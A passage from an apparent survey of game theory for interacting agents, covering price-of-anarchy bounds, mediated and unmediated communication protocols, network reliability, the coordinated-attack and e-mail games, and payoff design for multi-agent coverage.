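Subtracting *μC*(*x*) from both ends and dividing by 1 − *μ* gives *C*(*x*) ≤ *λ*/(1 − *μ*) × *C*(*y*). The price of anarchy is therefore at most *λ*/(1 − *μ*).

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only in the first inequality, and only for a switch to *y*ᵢ, an action that doesn't depend on *x*. If a mediator draws *x* from a distribution, the same steps hold on average as long as no agent would do better by committing to *y*ᵢ before hearing its recommendation. A distribution that satisfies this for every agent and every fixed action is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because an agent that can't gain by switching after any particular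 recommendation can't gain by committing to one action in advance. The bound therefore covers correlated equilibria and, by the revelation principle, cheap talk before a game without private information.

Agents don't need a mediator, or even messages, to end up within the bound. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done per round, on average, by playing the best single action throughout while the others played as they did. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes a simple rule that keeps regret low. In each round, the agent chooses at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the average payoff each action would have earned so far. With *m* actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, regret falls to *ε* after a number of rounds proportional to (log *m*)/*ε*². If every agent does this, the record of joint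 play is approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents need to know only their own payoffs and what the others have done. (What they can achieve with less information is a later question.)

If the agents' regrets add up to *R*, the average total cost is at most (*λC*(*y*) + *R*)/(1 − *μ*), so regret raises the bound by *R*/(1 − *μ*). Anyone with the payoffs and the record of play can compute *R* without knowing how the agents work.

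In the four-agent stag hunt, a similar argument works without *λ* or *μ*. Hunting hare always yields 3, so no coarse correlated equilibrium is worse than everyone hunting hare, and the price of anarchy stays at 10/3. Agents without regret also can't keep failing to coordinate, with three hunting stag and one hunting hare, because each stag hunter would regret not having hunted hare.

### Linear congestion games

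In a linear congestion game, each agent uses one or more resources, such as roads, and a resource's cost to each user rises linearly with the number of users. The Braess game is an example. Suppose a resource costs each user *c* times the number of users plus a constant *d*, and that it has *j* users under *x* and *k* users under *y*. An agent that switches to it alone finds at most *j* + 1 users there, including itself. The switches to this resource therefore add at most *ck*(*j* + 1) + *dk* to the left side of the smoothness condition. For whole numbers,

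*k*(*j* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*k*² + (1/3)*j*².

When *k* = 1, the right side exceeds the left by (*j* − 1)(*j* − 2)/3, which is never negative for a whole number *j*. For any other *k*, the inequality holds for every *j*. The resource's total cost is *ck*² + *dk* under *y* and *cj*² + *dj* under *x*, so summing over resources gives the smoothness condition with *λ* = 5/3 and *μ* = 1/3. The bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

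Three agents are enough to reach a ratio of 5/2. There are six links, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and an agent's cost on each link it uses is the number of agents using that link. Each agent can use either the two links with its own number, or the A links of both other agents plus the B link of the next agent (agent 1 comes after agent 3). If all three use their own links, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 6. If all three choose the other option, every A link has two users and every B link has one, so each agent has a cost of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the total is 15. An agent that switched alone to its own links would share its A link with two others and its B link with one, at a cost of 3 + 2 = 5, so no agent gains by switching. The ratio of the two totals is 15/6 = 5/2.

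The bound is lower when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, because a driver that switches no longer adds to the congestion it meets. The inequality then becomes *kj* ≤ *k*² + *j*²/4, which holds for all real numbers and gives a bound of 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. A particular game's price of anarchy can be well below the bound for its class. In the 18-driver Braess game, where taking the bridge is strictly dominant, it is 1.21 with or without communication.

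### When agents have private information

The smoothness argument compares each agent's action with one that it could have chosen by itself. Private information makes this comparison harder, because an agent's efficient action may depend on the other agents' types, which it doesn't know. The usual solution is for the agent to sample types for the others from the known distribution, then play the action that would be efficient given its own true type and the sampled ones. If types are independent, the sampled types have the same distribution as the real ones, and the proof works as long as the others' actions don't depend on this agent's type.

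A mediator that collects reports can break that last condition, since it may use one agent's report to choose another's recommendation. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, therefore considers communication equilibria that are strategy-representable, meaning that the mediator could have produced the same outcomes without hearing any reports, by drawing in advance a plan for each agent that lists an action for every type. Fujii shows that most smoothness bounds for Nash equilibria with private information also hold for these communication equilibria, provided that types are independent and each agent's payoff depends on its own type but not on the others'.

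Agents can also reach such an equilibrium by learning. Ordinary swap regret measures how much an agent could have gained by using a fixed rule to replace each action it chose with another. Untruthful swap regret also counts gains from lying, where the agent acts as it would have with a different type and then applies such a rule to those actions. In a communication equilibrium, no agent can gain from these deviations. If every agent keeps its untruthful swap regret low, the record of play approaches a strategy-representable communication equilibrium. Fujii gives an efficient algorithm for keeping this regret low and proves that no algorithm can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor.

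### What the mediator knows

In *The power of mediators*, Fujii (2025) studies how both prices depend on what the mediator knows about the agents' types. The paper covers games in which extra contributions bring diminishing returns. For example, volunteers with different abilities each pick a task, and welfare is the number of different tasks completed. Welfare in these games is at least the sum of the agents' payoffs. In a "valid utility game", each agent's payoff is at least what it adds to welfare, as when volunteers who do the same task share the credit equally. In a "basic utility game", the payoff is exactly what the agent adds, so two volunteers who do the same task both get nothing.

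Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in valid utility games without private information. The bound follows from a version of the smoothness argument for payoffs. In equilibrium, each agent gets at least what it would get by switching to its efficient action. That payoff is at least what the action would add to welfare. Because of diminishing returns, these additions total at least the efficient welfare minus the equilibrium welfare. Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least half the efficient level.

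When agents have private information, the benchmark becomes the welfare that a planner who knew every agent's type could achieve. The table gives the highest possible values of the price of anarchy when types are independent.

| What the mediator knows | Price of anarchy in valid utility games | Price of stability in basic utility games |
|---|---|---|
| No types; it gives each agent a plan covering every type | 2 | 1.58 |
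| Reported types, which it can't check | 2 | Between 1.25 and 1.58 |
| True types | Between 2.27 and 3.16 | 1 |

The first row also holds for Nash equilibria without a mediator. The 1.58 is *e*/(*e* − 1), and it arises because agents can't divide up the work when they don't know one another's types. Suppose there are *n* volunteers and *n* tasks, and each volunteer can do only a few randomly chosen tasks. A planner who knew everyone's abilities could almost always find a different task for each volunteer. Volunteers who know only their own abilities sometimes pick the same task, and even if they follow the best plan, about 37 per cent of the tasks go undone.

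A mediator that knows the true types can eliminate this loss, but it can also do more damage than one that relies on reports. In Fujii's example, half the agents can do only one task each, which chance assigns, and the other half can do any task. If a flexible agent does a task, inflexible agents get no credit for it. Efficiency requires the flexible agents to take tasks that nobody else is doing, which completes about 89 per cent of all tasks. The harmful mediator pairs each flexible agent with a different inflexible one and tells it to do its partner's task. Every task that the flexible agents do then duplicates someone else's work, and the group completes only about 39 per cent. A flexible agent that disobeys gains nothing, because it expects as much competition on any other task. The ratio is 2.27. (Fujii leaves open whether the price of anarchy can exceed 2 in basic utility games.)

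This can't happen in a communication equilibrium, because an inflexible agent would have a reason to lie. By reporting a random task, it could send its flexible partner elsewhere and perhaps get credit for its own work. The proof for unverified reports also relies on the ability to misreport. An agent considering a switch can also report an invented type, so the others' recommendations no longer depend on its true type. This restores the bound of 2 without requiring strategy representability.

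The possibility of lying also limits what a helpful mediator can do. In another of Fujii's examples, one agent has no choice, but its type determines whether it covers an item worth 2 or one worth almost nothing. A second agent can cover either both of those items or a separate item worth 1. Whatever its type, the first agent earns something only if the second takes the separate item, so its report can't reveal its type. The second agent therefore always covers the first two items. Welfare is about 2, while the optimum averages about 2.5, which gives the ratio of 1.25 in the table. A mediator that could verify the type would achieve the optimum.

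These results all assume independent types. When types can be correlated, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to √*n* for *n* agents, whatever the mediator knows. The price of stability grows at the same rate if the mediator doesn't learn the types, and stays at 1 if it knows them. If the mediator relies on agents' unverified reports of their types, Fujii proves only that the price of stability can be at least 1.25.

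An example with 100 agents shows how much communication can raise welfare in this setting. Each agent has a list of ten numbers. The lists are identical except in one position, chosen at random, where every agent has a different number. Each agent picks a position, and welfare is the number of different combinations of position and number that the group picks. Agents who could compare their lists would all pick the position where the lists differ, for a welfare of 100. Without communication, they have to guess, and no plan achieves an average welfare above 20. If each agent's payoff is what it adds to welfare, reporting honestly to a mediator is an equilibrium here, because it gives every agent the highest payoff it could get.

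### What short messages cannot achieve

Roughgarden describes an obstacle to lowering the price of anarchy by changing the rules of the game. The obstacle depends on the length of the messages the agents can send. In his setting, *m* items are auctioned to *k* bidders, and each bidder has a private value for every possible bundle of items. With 30 items, each bidder has more than a billion values. In practical auctions, bidders report far less. In a simultaneous first-price auction, for example, a bidder makes one bid for each item, and the highest bidder on an item wins it and pays that bid. Welfare is the total value of the bundles to their winners. Payments don't affect it because they only transfer money.

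If no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts, the price of anarchy of this auction is at most 2. To find out whether different rules could do better, Roughgarden starts from a result about communication that ignores incentives. Suppose someone who knows every bidder's values wants to prove to the bidders that no allocation has high welfare, and each bidder can check the proof only against its own values. When the number of items, *m*, is much larger than the square of the number of bidders, the proof may have to be exponentially long in *m*, even if it only needs to rule out allocations with about twice a given level of welfare.

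An auction with a price of anarchy below 2 would provide a shorter proof:

1. The prover announces an approximate Nash equilibrium of the auction and the value that each bidder expects to win in it.
2. Each bidder uses its own values to check that it couldn't gain much by bidding differently and that the figure announced for it is correct.
3. The bidders add up the figures to get the equilibrium's welfare. Since the price of anarchy is below 2, no allocation can be twice as good.

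Every game has an approximate equilibrium with a short description, whose length depends on the logarithm of the number of possible bids. The proof above is therefore short unless bids can be exponentially long, and a short proof would contradict the communication result. So an auction with a price of anarchy below 2 must allow bids that are exponentially long in the number of items. Where bundles can be worth more than their parts, the same argument shows that no auction with short bids can guarantee a price of anarchy below *k*. Giving everything to the bidder who values the whole collection most would also achieve a factor of *k*.

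These are worst-case results over all the values bidders might have, and they concern approximate equilibria. Roughgarden leaves open whether they hold for exact equilibria. The underlying communication result applies even to bidders that cooperate perfectly, so better incentives wouldn't remove the obstacle.

### Learners outside the guarantee

Many learning agents don't keep their regret low, so the smoothness bound doesn't apply to them. Q-learning is a common example. In its simplest form, an agent keeps an estimate of each action's payoff, usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, and moves that estimate part of the way towards the payoff it receives. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, ran 100 such agents for 100,000 rounds in a Braess game where each driver's cost is 2 if everyone takes the bridge and 1.5 if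 they split evenly between the older routes. The agents chose a route at random 1 per cent of the time and exchanged no messages.

Average travel times were shorter than in equilibrium, and they moved in cycles, falling suddenly from near 2 towards 1.5 and then creeping back up. This resembles the Edgeworth cycles that economists see in some price wars, where firms gradually undercut one another until one of them raises its price sharply. In the routing game, the cycles arise because an agent updates only its estimate for the route it took, so its other estimates go out of date. When agents updated their estimates for all routes equally quickly, the cycles could disappear.

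Carissimo and colleagues describe the better outcomes as collusion, meaning that agents do better than in the equilibrium of a single round. In this game, almost any failure to reach that equilibrium meets the definition, because the equilibrium is as bad as any outcome can be. If shares *a* and *b* of the drivers use the two variable roads, the average cost is 2 − *a*(1 − *a*) − *b*(1 − *b*), which never exceeds the equilibrium cost of 2. Drivers who picked one of the three routes at random in every round would have an average cost of about 1.56, close to the optimum.

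The gains also depend on all the agents learning in the same way. Travel times were lowest when every agent moved its estimate 60 to 80 per cent of the way towards the latest payoff. But if all the others used 60 per cent, a designer could shorten its own agent's trips by choosing about 1 per cent. In the simulations, whenever all the agents shared a setting, at least one designer could gain by switching to another. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers who each choose the best setting for their own agent end up with little or no improvement on the Nash equilibrium.

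Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, added a recommender that sends each agent a private signal before every round. The agents keep separate estimates for each signal and need not treat a signal as advice. The recommender can read all of these estimates. It searches for signals that will lead agents to choose the intended routes, and for signals that will make the bridge seem worse than it is. More signals give it a better chance of finding one that produces the intended choice.

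The simulations used 100 to 900 agents and 3 to 93 signals, and random exploration faded out over 10,000 rounds. Without signals, the agents settled on an outcome between the Nash equilibrium and the optimum. Well-chosen signals made little difference with only 3 signals, but with 93 they brought the group very close to the optimum. Random signals gave the worst results, and with 3 of them the agents reached the Nash equilibrium.

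A mediator can't help in the Braess game when the agents understand their payoffs, but this recommender succeeds by keeping their estimates wrong. Carissimo and colleagues describe this as "tricking" the learners, and they warn that someone could use the same method to steer agents towards other goals. They also acknowledge that no real recommender could know every agent's estimates. Even with that knowledge, the result would be fragile if any agent learned the true costs. With 100 drivers split evenly between the two older routes, a driver that ignored its signal and took the bridge would cut its cost from 1.5 to 1.01.

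## Which message networks can replace a trusted mediator?

The mediators described so far are honest and can reach every agent privately, but agents may not have such a mediator. Gerardi (2002), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, points out that even a machine acting as mediator needs an impartial programmer, because any of the agents would program it in its own favour. Agents can instead do the mediator's work by talking among themselves. They then have to draw a random outcome that none of them can rig, and each must learn its own action without learning the others'.

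### Tossing a coin by conversation

*Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) uses the game of Chicken, in which two agents each either yield or press on. Each gets 4 if both yield and 0 if both press on. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. Exactly one agent yields in each of the two pure equilibria, so the agents may want to toss a coin to decide which one yields.

They can do this with a jointly controlled lottery. Each agent picks 0 or 1 at random, and they announce their bits at the same time. If the bits match, one agent yields, and if they differ, the other does. Neither agent can bias the result through its choice of bit, because the other's bit is equally likely to match it or not. Each agent's expected payoff is 3.5, and neither gains by ignoring the result, because both possible outcomes are equilibria.

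The lottery fails if the agents speak in turn, because the second speaker hears the first bit and can choose its own so that the sum makes the other agent yield. To prevent this, the first speaker can encrypt its bit and release the key only after hearing the reply. It could still refuse to release the key if it disliked the result, so the agents would also need a rule for that case, such as making whoever refuses yield.

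Public talk of any length can only mix Nash equilibria, like the public coin toss in Aumann's game, so the total payoff in Chicken can't exceed 7. A mediator can achieve an average total of 22/3 by choosing with equal probability among the three outcomes in which the players don't both press on. Larger groups are also limited to mixing Nash equilibria if everyone reads and understands every message. The broadcast network that El Mir and colleagues gave their four language models could support a public lottery, but it could support private recommendations only if the agents encrypted some messages.

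Misunderstanding can help agents do without the mediator. Blume supposes that each agent understands the other's announcement with probability 2/3 and doesn't know whether the other has understood its own. An agent follows the lottery if it understands the announcement, and yields otherwise. The three outcomes in which at least one agent yields then each have probability 1/3, as with the mediator. An agent that hasn't understood expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, so either action gives it 10/3 on average and it gains nothing by pressing on.

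When one of two agents has private information, Aumann and Hart (2003) show in *Long Cheap Talk* that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, though it may still achieve less than a mediator. Arieli and colleagues prove that if the uninformed agent has only two actions, a mediator can't improve on a long conversation for either agent, but that with three actions it can sometimes help both.

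### Private recommendations without a mediator

With more agents, private messages can do what public ones can't. In Gerardi's small example, agents A, B and C want to draw one of three outcomes with equal probability, and C should learn only its own action in that outcome.

1. A secretly picks two random reorderings of the outcomes, *σ* and *α*. B secretly picks an outcome *x* at random. The group's outcome is *σ*(*x*), which nobody can work out yet, because A doesn't know *x* and B doesn't know *σ*.
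2. A sends B the combined reordering *ασ*, which applies *σ* and then *α*. Since *α* is random, this tells B nothing about *σ*.
3. B applies the combined reordering to *x* and sends C the result, *ασ*(*x*). This is the group's outcome in a code that only A knows.
4. A sends C a table listing C's action for each coded outcome, and C looks up its own.

If two outcomes assign C the same action, C can't tell which one the group has drawn. However, B could send C a false result, and C would then play the wrong action.

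In 1992, Imre Bárány showed that four or more agents can reach any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities by exchanging messages among themselves. In his protocol, two agents send each important message to a third, which compares the copies. If the copies differ, the receiver reports cheating, and the agents check the record of past messages. They then hold the cheat to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Forges used this protocol to obtain the corresponding result for communication equilibria.

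Gerardi objects that the threat may not be credible. Punishing the cheat may hurt the punishers, and a receiver that notices a discrepancy may prefer to keep quiet. His own protocol has three agents send each message to a fourth, which believes the majority. A lone liar then changes nothing and nobody has to punish it, but the protocol needs five agents. (Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, also uses five agents in a protocol that allows probabilities such as √2/2.)

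Four agents are enough to replace a trusted mediator, even without threats that they wouldn't want to carry out. In *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024), the agents run eleven versions of the conversation in parallel. In one version, everyone takes part normally. In each of six others, a different pair exchanges no direct messages, and in each of the remaining four, a different agent sends nothing. If the agents detect cheating, they act on a version in which none shows up or, if there is no such version, on the one in which the cheater was silent. Every version gives the same distribution of actions, so the cheater gains nothing. The agents can take turns sending messages for most of the conversation, but they have to send them simultaneously in the closing stages.

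### How many colluding agents can a group withstand?

These protocols protect against one deviator at a time, but agents may also collude. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives an example in which each of *n* agents chooses 0 or 1. If at most one agent chooses 1, everyone gets 0. If two or more do, each of them gets 1 and everyone else gets −1. Universal 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two agents would gain by switching together. The paper calls an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* agents can make all its members better off by deviating. If *n* > 3*k*, agents can reproduce every *k*-resilient equilibrium that a mediator makes possible, without relying on threats they would not want to carry out.

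The number three comes from the difficulty of working out who is lying. With only three agents, if C tells A that B sent them contradictory messages, A can't tell whether B did so or C is lying. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018) base proofs on this sort of difficulty by relating mediation to Byzantine agreement, the problem of getting computers to agree when some of them may send false messages. They also allow for *t* malicious agents, which might do anything because nobody knows their preferences. The table gives the number of agents that suffices in each case, assuming that every pair has a private link and messages arrive in fixed rounds.

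| What else the agents have | Agents needed | One self-interested deviator | One self-interested and one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 4 | 7 |
| Known payoffs and a punishment | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 3 | 6 |
| A broadcast channel | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | *n* > *k* + *t* | 2 | 3 |

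A punishment is a plan that leaves every agent worse off than in the intended equilibrium, even if up to *k* + *t* agents don't follow it. A public-key infrastructure lets agents verify who wrote a message. In the last three rows, the replacement is approximate. An agent may gain a little by deviating, but the group can make that gain as small as it likes.

For each of the first four rows, Abraham and colleagues prove that with fewer agents, some game has a mediated equilibrium that talk can't reproduce under that row's assumptions. Many other games may be easier, so three agents may sometimes be able to do without a mediator. But no general method works for all three-agent games unless the agents have something extra.

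Protocols that rely on punishment also take more time. With three agents, no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for every game, even if a punishment is available, because the threat stops deterring deviation at some point before the conversation ends. The bounded three-agent protocol that Elchanan Ben-Porath published in 2003 therefore cannot work for every game. The protocols that do work have no maximum length, but on average they finish after a constant number of rounds. With two agents and cryptography, the average length has to depend on the payoffs or on how much a deviator may gain.

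If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, the requirement in the first row rises from *n* > 3*k* to *n* > 4*k* when there are no malicious agents, because the other agents can't tell an agent that refuses to send a message from one whose message is late. Tolerating one deviator then takes five agents instead of four. Designers of software agents can avoid this by making every agent wait for each round to finish, if they can guarantee delivery.

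Abraham and colleagues concede that these methods still require trust. The agents don't need to trust a mediator, but they must trust their private links and, in the last row, whoever issues the keys.

### When messages pass through other agents

In many networks, some agents can reach each other only through go-betweens. Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020), in *Robust Communication on Networks*, study an informed sender and a receiver that has to choose an action. They ask when the network lets these two achieve whatever they could by talking directly, regardless of what the go-betweens want. The protocol must also work if one go-between deviates in every round, even if it is a different one each time. This is possible exactly when the sender and receiver have a direct link or two disjoint paths, meaning routes with no go-between in common.

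If every route between the sender and the receiver passes through the same agent, that agent can invent the whole conversation that would have taken place if the sender had known something else, and the receiver can't tell the difference. The receiver therefore can't rely on anything it hears, even if its interests match the sender's perfectly.

Two paths seem too few, since a receiver that gets two different messages can't tell which is correct. Even with three paths, a simple majority vote can fail if each path has two go-betweens. One go-between could alter the message on the first path in one round, and another could alter it on the second path in the next, leaving the receiver with three different messages.

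Laclau and colleagues solve this by letting the sender expose lies. A simplified version takes six rounds on a ring of four, with the sender and receiver opposite each other. In round one, the sender gives its message to both go-betweens. In each later round, each go-between repeats the message to both the sender and the receiver, with a fresh random number attached. If one go-between changes the message, the sender notices and tells the other go-between the number attached to the changed message. The other go-between passes this number to the receiver as a complaint. The number proves that the complaint came from the sender, because the other go-between could hardly have guessed it. The receiver accepts any message that both go-betweens send in the same round. Otherwise, it accepts a message that a single go-between sends three times, unless the receiver has meanwhile received a valid complaint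 about the first of the three.

A line and a star both fail the test, because each inner agent in a line controls all communication between its two sides, and the hub of a star controls all communication between the other agents. If everyone could trust the hub, it could act as the mediator. Linking the two ends of a line turns it into a ring, where any two agents are either neighbours or have two disjoint paths between them.

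If the two paths contain *m* agents in all, including the sender and receiver, the general protocol takes up to 1 + (*m* − 3)(2*m* − 3) rounds, which is 6 for a ring of four agents and 120 for a ring of ten. The agents must also be able to send a message to several neighbours at once, with each recipient knowing that the others have received it. With private messages alone, reliable transmission is impossible even on the ring of four.

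Go-betweens can even be an advantage. Laclau and colleagues use an example from Farrell in which the sender knows which of two equally likely states holds, and the receiver picks *a*, *b* or *c*. The sender's payoff is listed first.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

A receiver that knew the state would pick *a* in state 1 and *c* in state 2, so the sender would claim to be in state 1 either way. In every equilibrium with direct talk, the receiver picks *b*, and the average total payoff is 3. A mediator can raise the average to 3.75 by recommending *b* in state 2 and tossing a fair coin to choose between *a* and *b* in state 1. When the receiver hears *b*, the probability of state 1 is 1/3, and *b* is still a best choice. The sender can't toss the coin itself, because in state 1 it would always say *a*.

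Two go-betweens on disjoint paths can replace this mediator. The sender tells both of them the state. The sender and one go-between then each pick a random number at the same time, and the sum of the numbers decides the coin toss, as in the jointly controlled lottery. The sender and both go-betweens each send the resulting recommendation to the receiver by the reliable protocol, and the receiver follows the majority. *Communication on Networks and Strong Reliability* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2022) shows that two disjoint paths are still necessary and sufficient when the agents' choices must also be rational after a deviation.

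Conversations can be much shorter if the agents don't need to keep anything private. In *Truthful Information Dissemination in General Asynchronous Networks*, Solodkin and Oshman (2021) have agents share all their information and then work out the mediator's recommendations themselves. Their protocol works on any network that stays connected when any one agent is removed, even if messages can be delayed. A ring meets this condition, but a star or a line of three or more agents doesn't. The number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of agents. However, the agents must have no reason to lie before they learn anything about the others, and they must dislike a failed protocol enough that the threat to abort deters cheating. The method also works only for equilibria that still hold when every agent knows all the information and recommendations. It could let agents agree on a leader,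 but it can't replace the mediator in Chicken, whose recommendations have to stay private.

In *Incentives and the structure of communication*, Rivera (2018) keeps the mediator but routes its messages through a general network, such as a hierarchy. Agents who relay these messages may have an incentive to interfere with other agents' reports or with the mediator's recommendations. Rivera gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the network's shape for it to preserve every communication equilibrium that direct, private contact with the mediator would allow. On networks that fail these conditions, some of those equilibria can be lost even if the mediator is trustworthy.

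### Messages that may not arrive

The protocols above assume that every message arrives eventually. The coordinated-attack problem, a standard example in computer science, drops that assumption. Two generals will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes to attack at dawn, but won't go ahead without knowing that the proposal arrived. The other confirms, but won't go ahead without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

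If messages can be lost, no number of confirmations can guarantee that two generals attack together. Suppose a plan did guarantee this, and had them attack after some number of successful deliveries. The sender of the last message would attack whether or not it arrived, so the receiver would have to attack without it too. The last message would then be unnecessary, and the same argument would remove the one before it, until the generals were attacking without having exchanged any messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) traces the problem to common knowledge. Each general must know of the attack, know that the other knows, and so on without end, and messages that might not arrive can't create that knowledge.

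*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that the problem can persist even when agents would accept a small risk. Two agents each choose A or B. Both get *M* if they both choose A in the more likely of two states, or both choose B in the less likely one. An agent that chooses B alone loses *L*, which is more than *M*. All other payoffs are zero. Only one agent learns the state. If it is the less likely one, that agent's computer sends a message to the other's, and the two computers automatically confirm each message they receive until a message is lost.

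If *M* = 1, *L* = 2 and each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, the computers send 100 messages on average. An agent that has received nothing chooses A, because the lack of a message makes the likelier state even more likely. If the informed agent's first message brings no confirmation, either the message was lost, which has probability 0.01, or the confirmation was, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. There is therefore a 50.25 per cent chance that the other agent has received nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would yield at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51, so the informed agent also chooses A. The same calculation applies to the other agent if its first confirmation brings no reply, and to each later message. Provided that the informed agent chooses A in the likelier state, the only equilibrium is for both agents always to choose A, however many messages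 get through, so they earn no more than they would without e-mail.

The automatic confirmations cause this failure. If the protocol allowed one message and no reply, the other agent would choose B on receiving it. In the less likely state, the informed agent would then expect a payoff of 0.99 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.97 from choosing B, and the two would succeed 99 per cent of the time. With one confirmation added, the informed agent would wait for it, and the success rate would fall to 98 per cent.

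Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player who saw 17 messages on the screen would refuse to choose B if *L* were only slightly above *M* and losses were rare. One explanation is that people don't carry the argument that far. The chain of reasoning needed to rule out B gets longer with every message, and an agent must also believe that the other agent reasons almost as far. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) shows that agents who reason only a limited number of steps can coordinate on B once enough messages have arrived. This explanation doesn't apply to agents that can carry the induction through, but the single-message protocol works for them too.

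### Who needs to know what about whom

In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, Chwe (2000) asks which networks let a group act together, assuming messages are reliable. Each agent will act only if the total number of agents acting reaches its threshold. Agents learn only their neighbours' thresholds, but everyone knows the shape of the network.

Suppose that four agents each have a threshold of 3, and that an agent loses a lot by joining a failed attempt. In a ring, each agent knows that it and its two neighbours are willing, which is enough to meet the threshold, but it knows nothing about the agent opposite. If that agent were unwilling, each neighbour would know of only two willing agents, including itself, and would stay out. So no agent can count on its neighbours, and nobody acts. Limited reasoning is less likely to lead the agents to act anyway here than in the e-mail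 game, because this argument takes only a couple of steps.

Moving one link can produce a network in which three of the agents form a triangle and the fourth is linked to only one of them. This network still has four links, but the three agents in the triangle all know one another's thresholds, and each knows that the other two do. They can act together without the fourth. If success required all four agents, each would have to hear from all the others, so the network would have to be complete.

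In general, Chwe finds that a network helps by informing later joiners about earlier ones and by creating common knowledge among agents who must join at the same stage. An agent willing to act alone needs no information, and one with a threshold of 2 only needs to hear about that agent, so one-way links are enough. Agents that will act only together need two-way links.

The triangle with a fourth agent attached allows three agents to act after a single exchange, but two of them can reach the fourth only through the third, which could lie. The ring has no such bottleneck, but it is useless after one exchange. If neighbours had a second round to pass on what they had heard, and did so honestly, all four agents in the ring would know enough to act.

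## What happens when agents see less of what others do?

Agents can also learn about one another by watching. The effect of a missing link in the observation network depends largely on whether a designer can choose the agents' payoffs. A designer of robots or sensors tries to choose payoffs that make every equilibrium good, which is easier if each agent knows what the others are doing. But some groups of agents with interests of their own do better when they know less.

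### Writing the agents' payoffs

Suppose several drones each pick one task, such as an area to watch. As with the volunteers described earlier, a second drone on the same task adds nothing to welfare, but here the tasks can differ in value. This is a set-cover problem. The designer has to set the payoffs before knowing which tasks will come up or which drones will be able to do them. A typical rule gives each drone the value of its task multiplied by a factor that depends only on how many drones are doing that task. A drone alone on its task gets the full value.

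As in the basic utility games described earlier, each agent's payoff under the marginal-contribution rule equals what it adds to welfare, so agents that share a task get nothing. The efficient outcome is an equilibrium, because any switch that raised an agent's payoff would raise welfare by the same amount. The price of stability is therefore 1, but the price of anarchy still reaches Vetta's limit of 2. Suppose tasks A and B are each worth 1, agent 1 can do either, and agent 2 can do only A or stay idle. If agent 1 does A and agent 2 stays idle, neither gains by switching. Welfare is 1, but it would be 2 if agent 1 did B and agent 2 did A.

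This equilibrium disappears if two agents on the same task each get a share *p* of its value, because agent 2 then joins agent 1 on A, and agent 1 leaves for B. But rewarding shared work can also draw agents to work that someone else is already doing. Suppose two agents can both do a task worth 1, and each also has a private task worth slightly less than *p*. Each prefers the common task whatever the other does, so welfare is 1 when it could have been almost 1 + *p*.

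In *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) work out the exact trade-off between the price of anarchy and the price of stability. If at most two agents can do the same task and *p* is no more than 1/2, the price of anarchy is 2 − *p* and the price of stability is 1 + *p*, so both are 1.5 when *p* = 1/2. With no limit on how many agents can share a task, the lowest achievable price of anarchy is about 1.58, and any rule that achieves it has the same price of stability. A rule with a price of stability of 1 has a price of anarchy of at least 2.

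One more piece of information removes the trade-off. In the first example, agent 2 has nothing useful to do itself, but it could take over A, which would push agent 1 on to B. Ramaswamy and colleagues have each agent compare the most valuable undone task it could do itself with the most valuable one that could be reached through a chain of such takeovers. If the task reached through takeovers is worth more, the agent is paid by the sharing rule; otherwise, it is paid by the marginal-contribution rule. This achieves a price of anarchy of 1.58 and a price of stability of 1.

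Designers can also find good rules by computer. The smoothness argument often gives loose bounds when payoffs don't add up to welfare, so Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games*, use a linear program to find the worst possible game. The program describes each resource only by how many agents use it in the equilibrium, in the optimum and in both. A second program finds the rule with the lowest price of anarchy. In one test with 20 agents, each resource's total cost grows with the square of its number of users. Splitting that cost equally gives a linear congestion game, with a price of anarchy of 5/2. The best rule lowers this to about 2. Charging each agent the cost it adds makes the efficient outcome an equilibrium, but raises the price of anarchy to about 3.

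### What a missing link costs

All these rules assume that agents can see who else is on a task. Suppose instead that agent 1, which can do A or B, can't see agent 2, which can do only A. Both tasks are worth 1. If both agents do A, agent 1 believes it is working alone and expects no more from B, so it stays. Welfare is 1 instead of 2. Changing the factor for shared tasks can't prevent this, because agent 1 believes it would be alone on either task. If B were worth slightly less than A, agent 1 would strictly prefer A and so duplicate agent 2's work.

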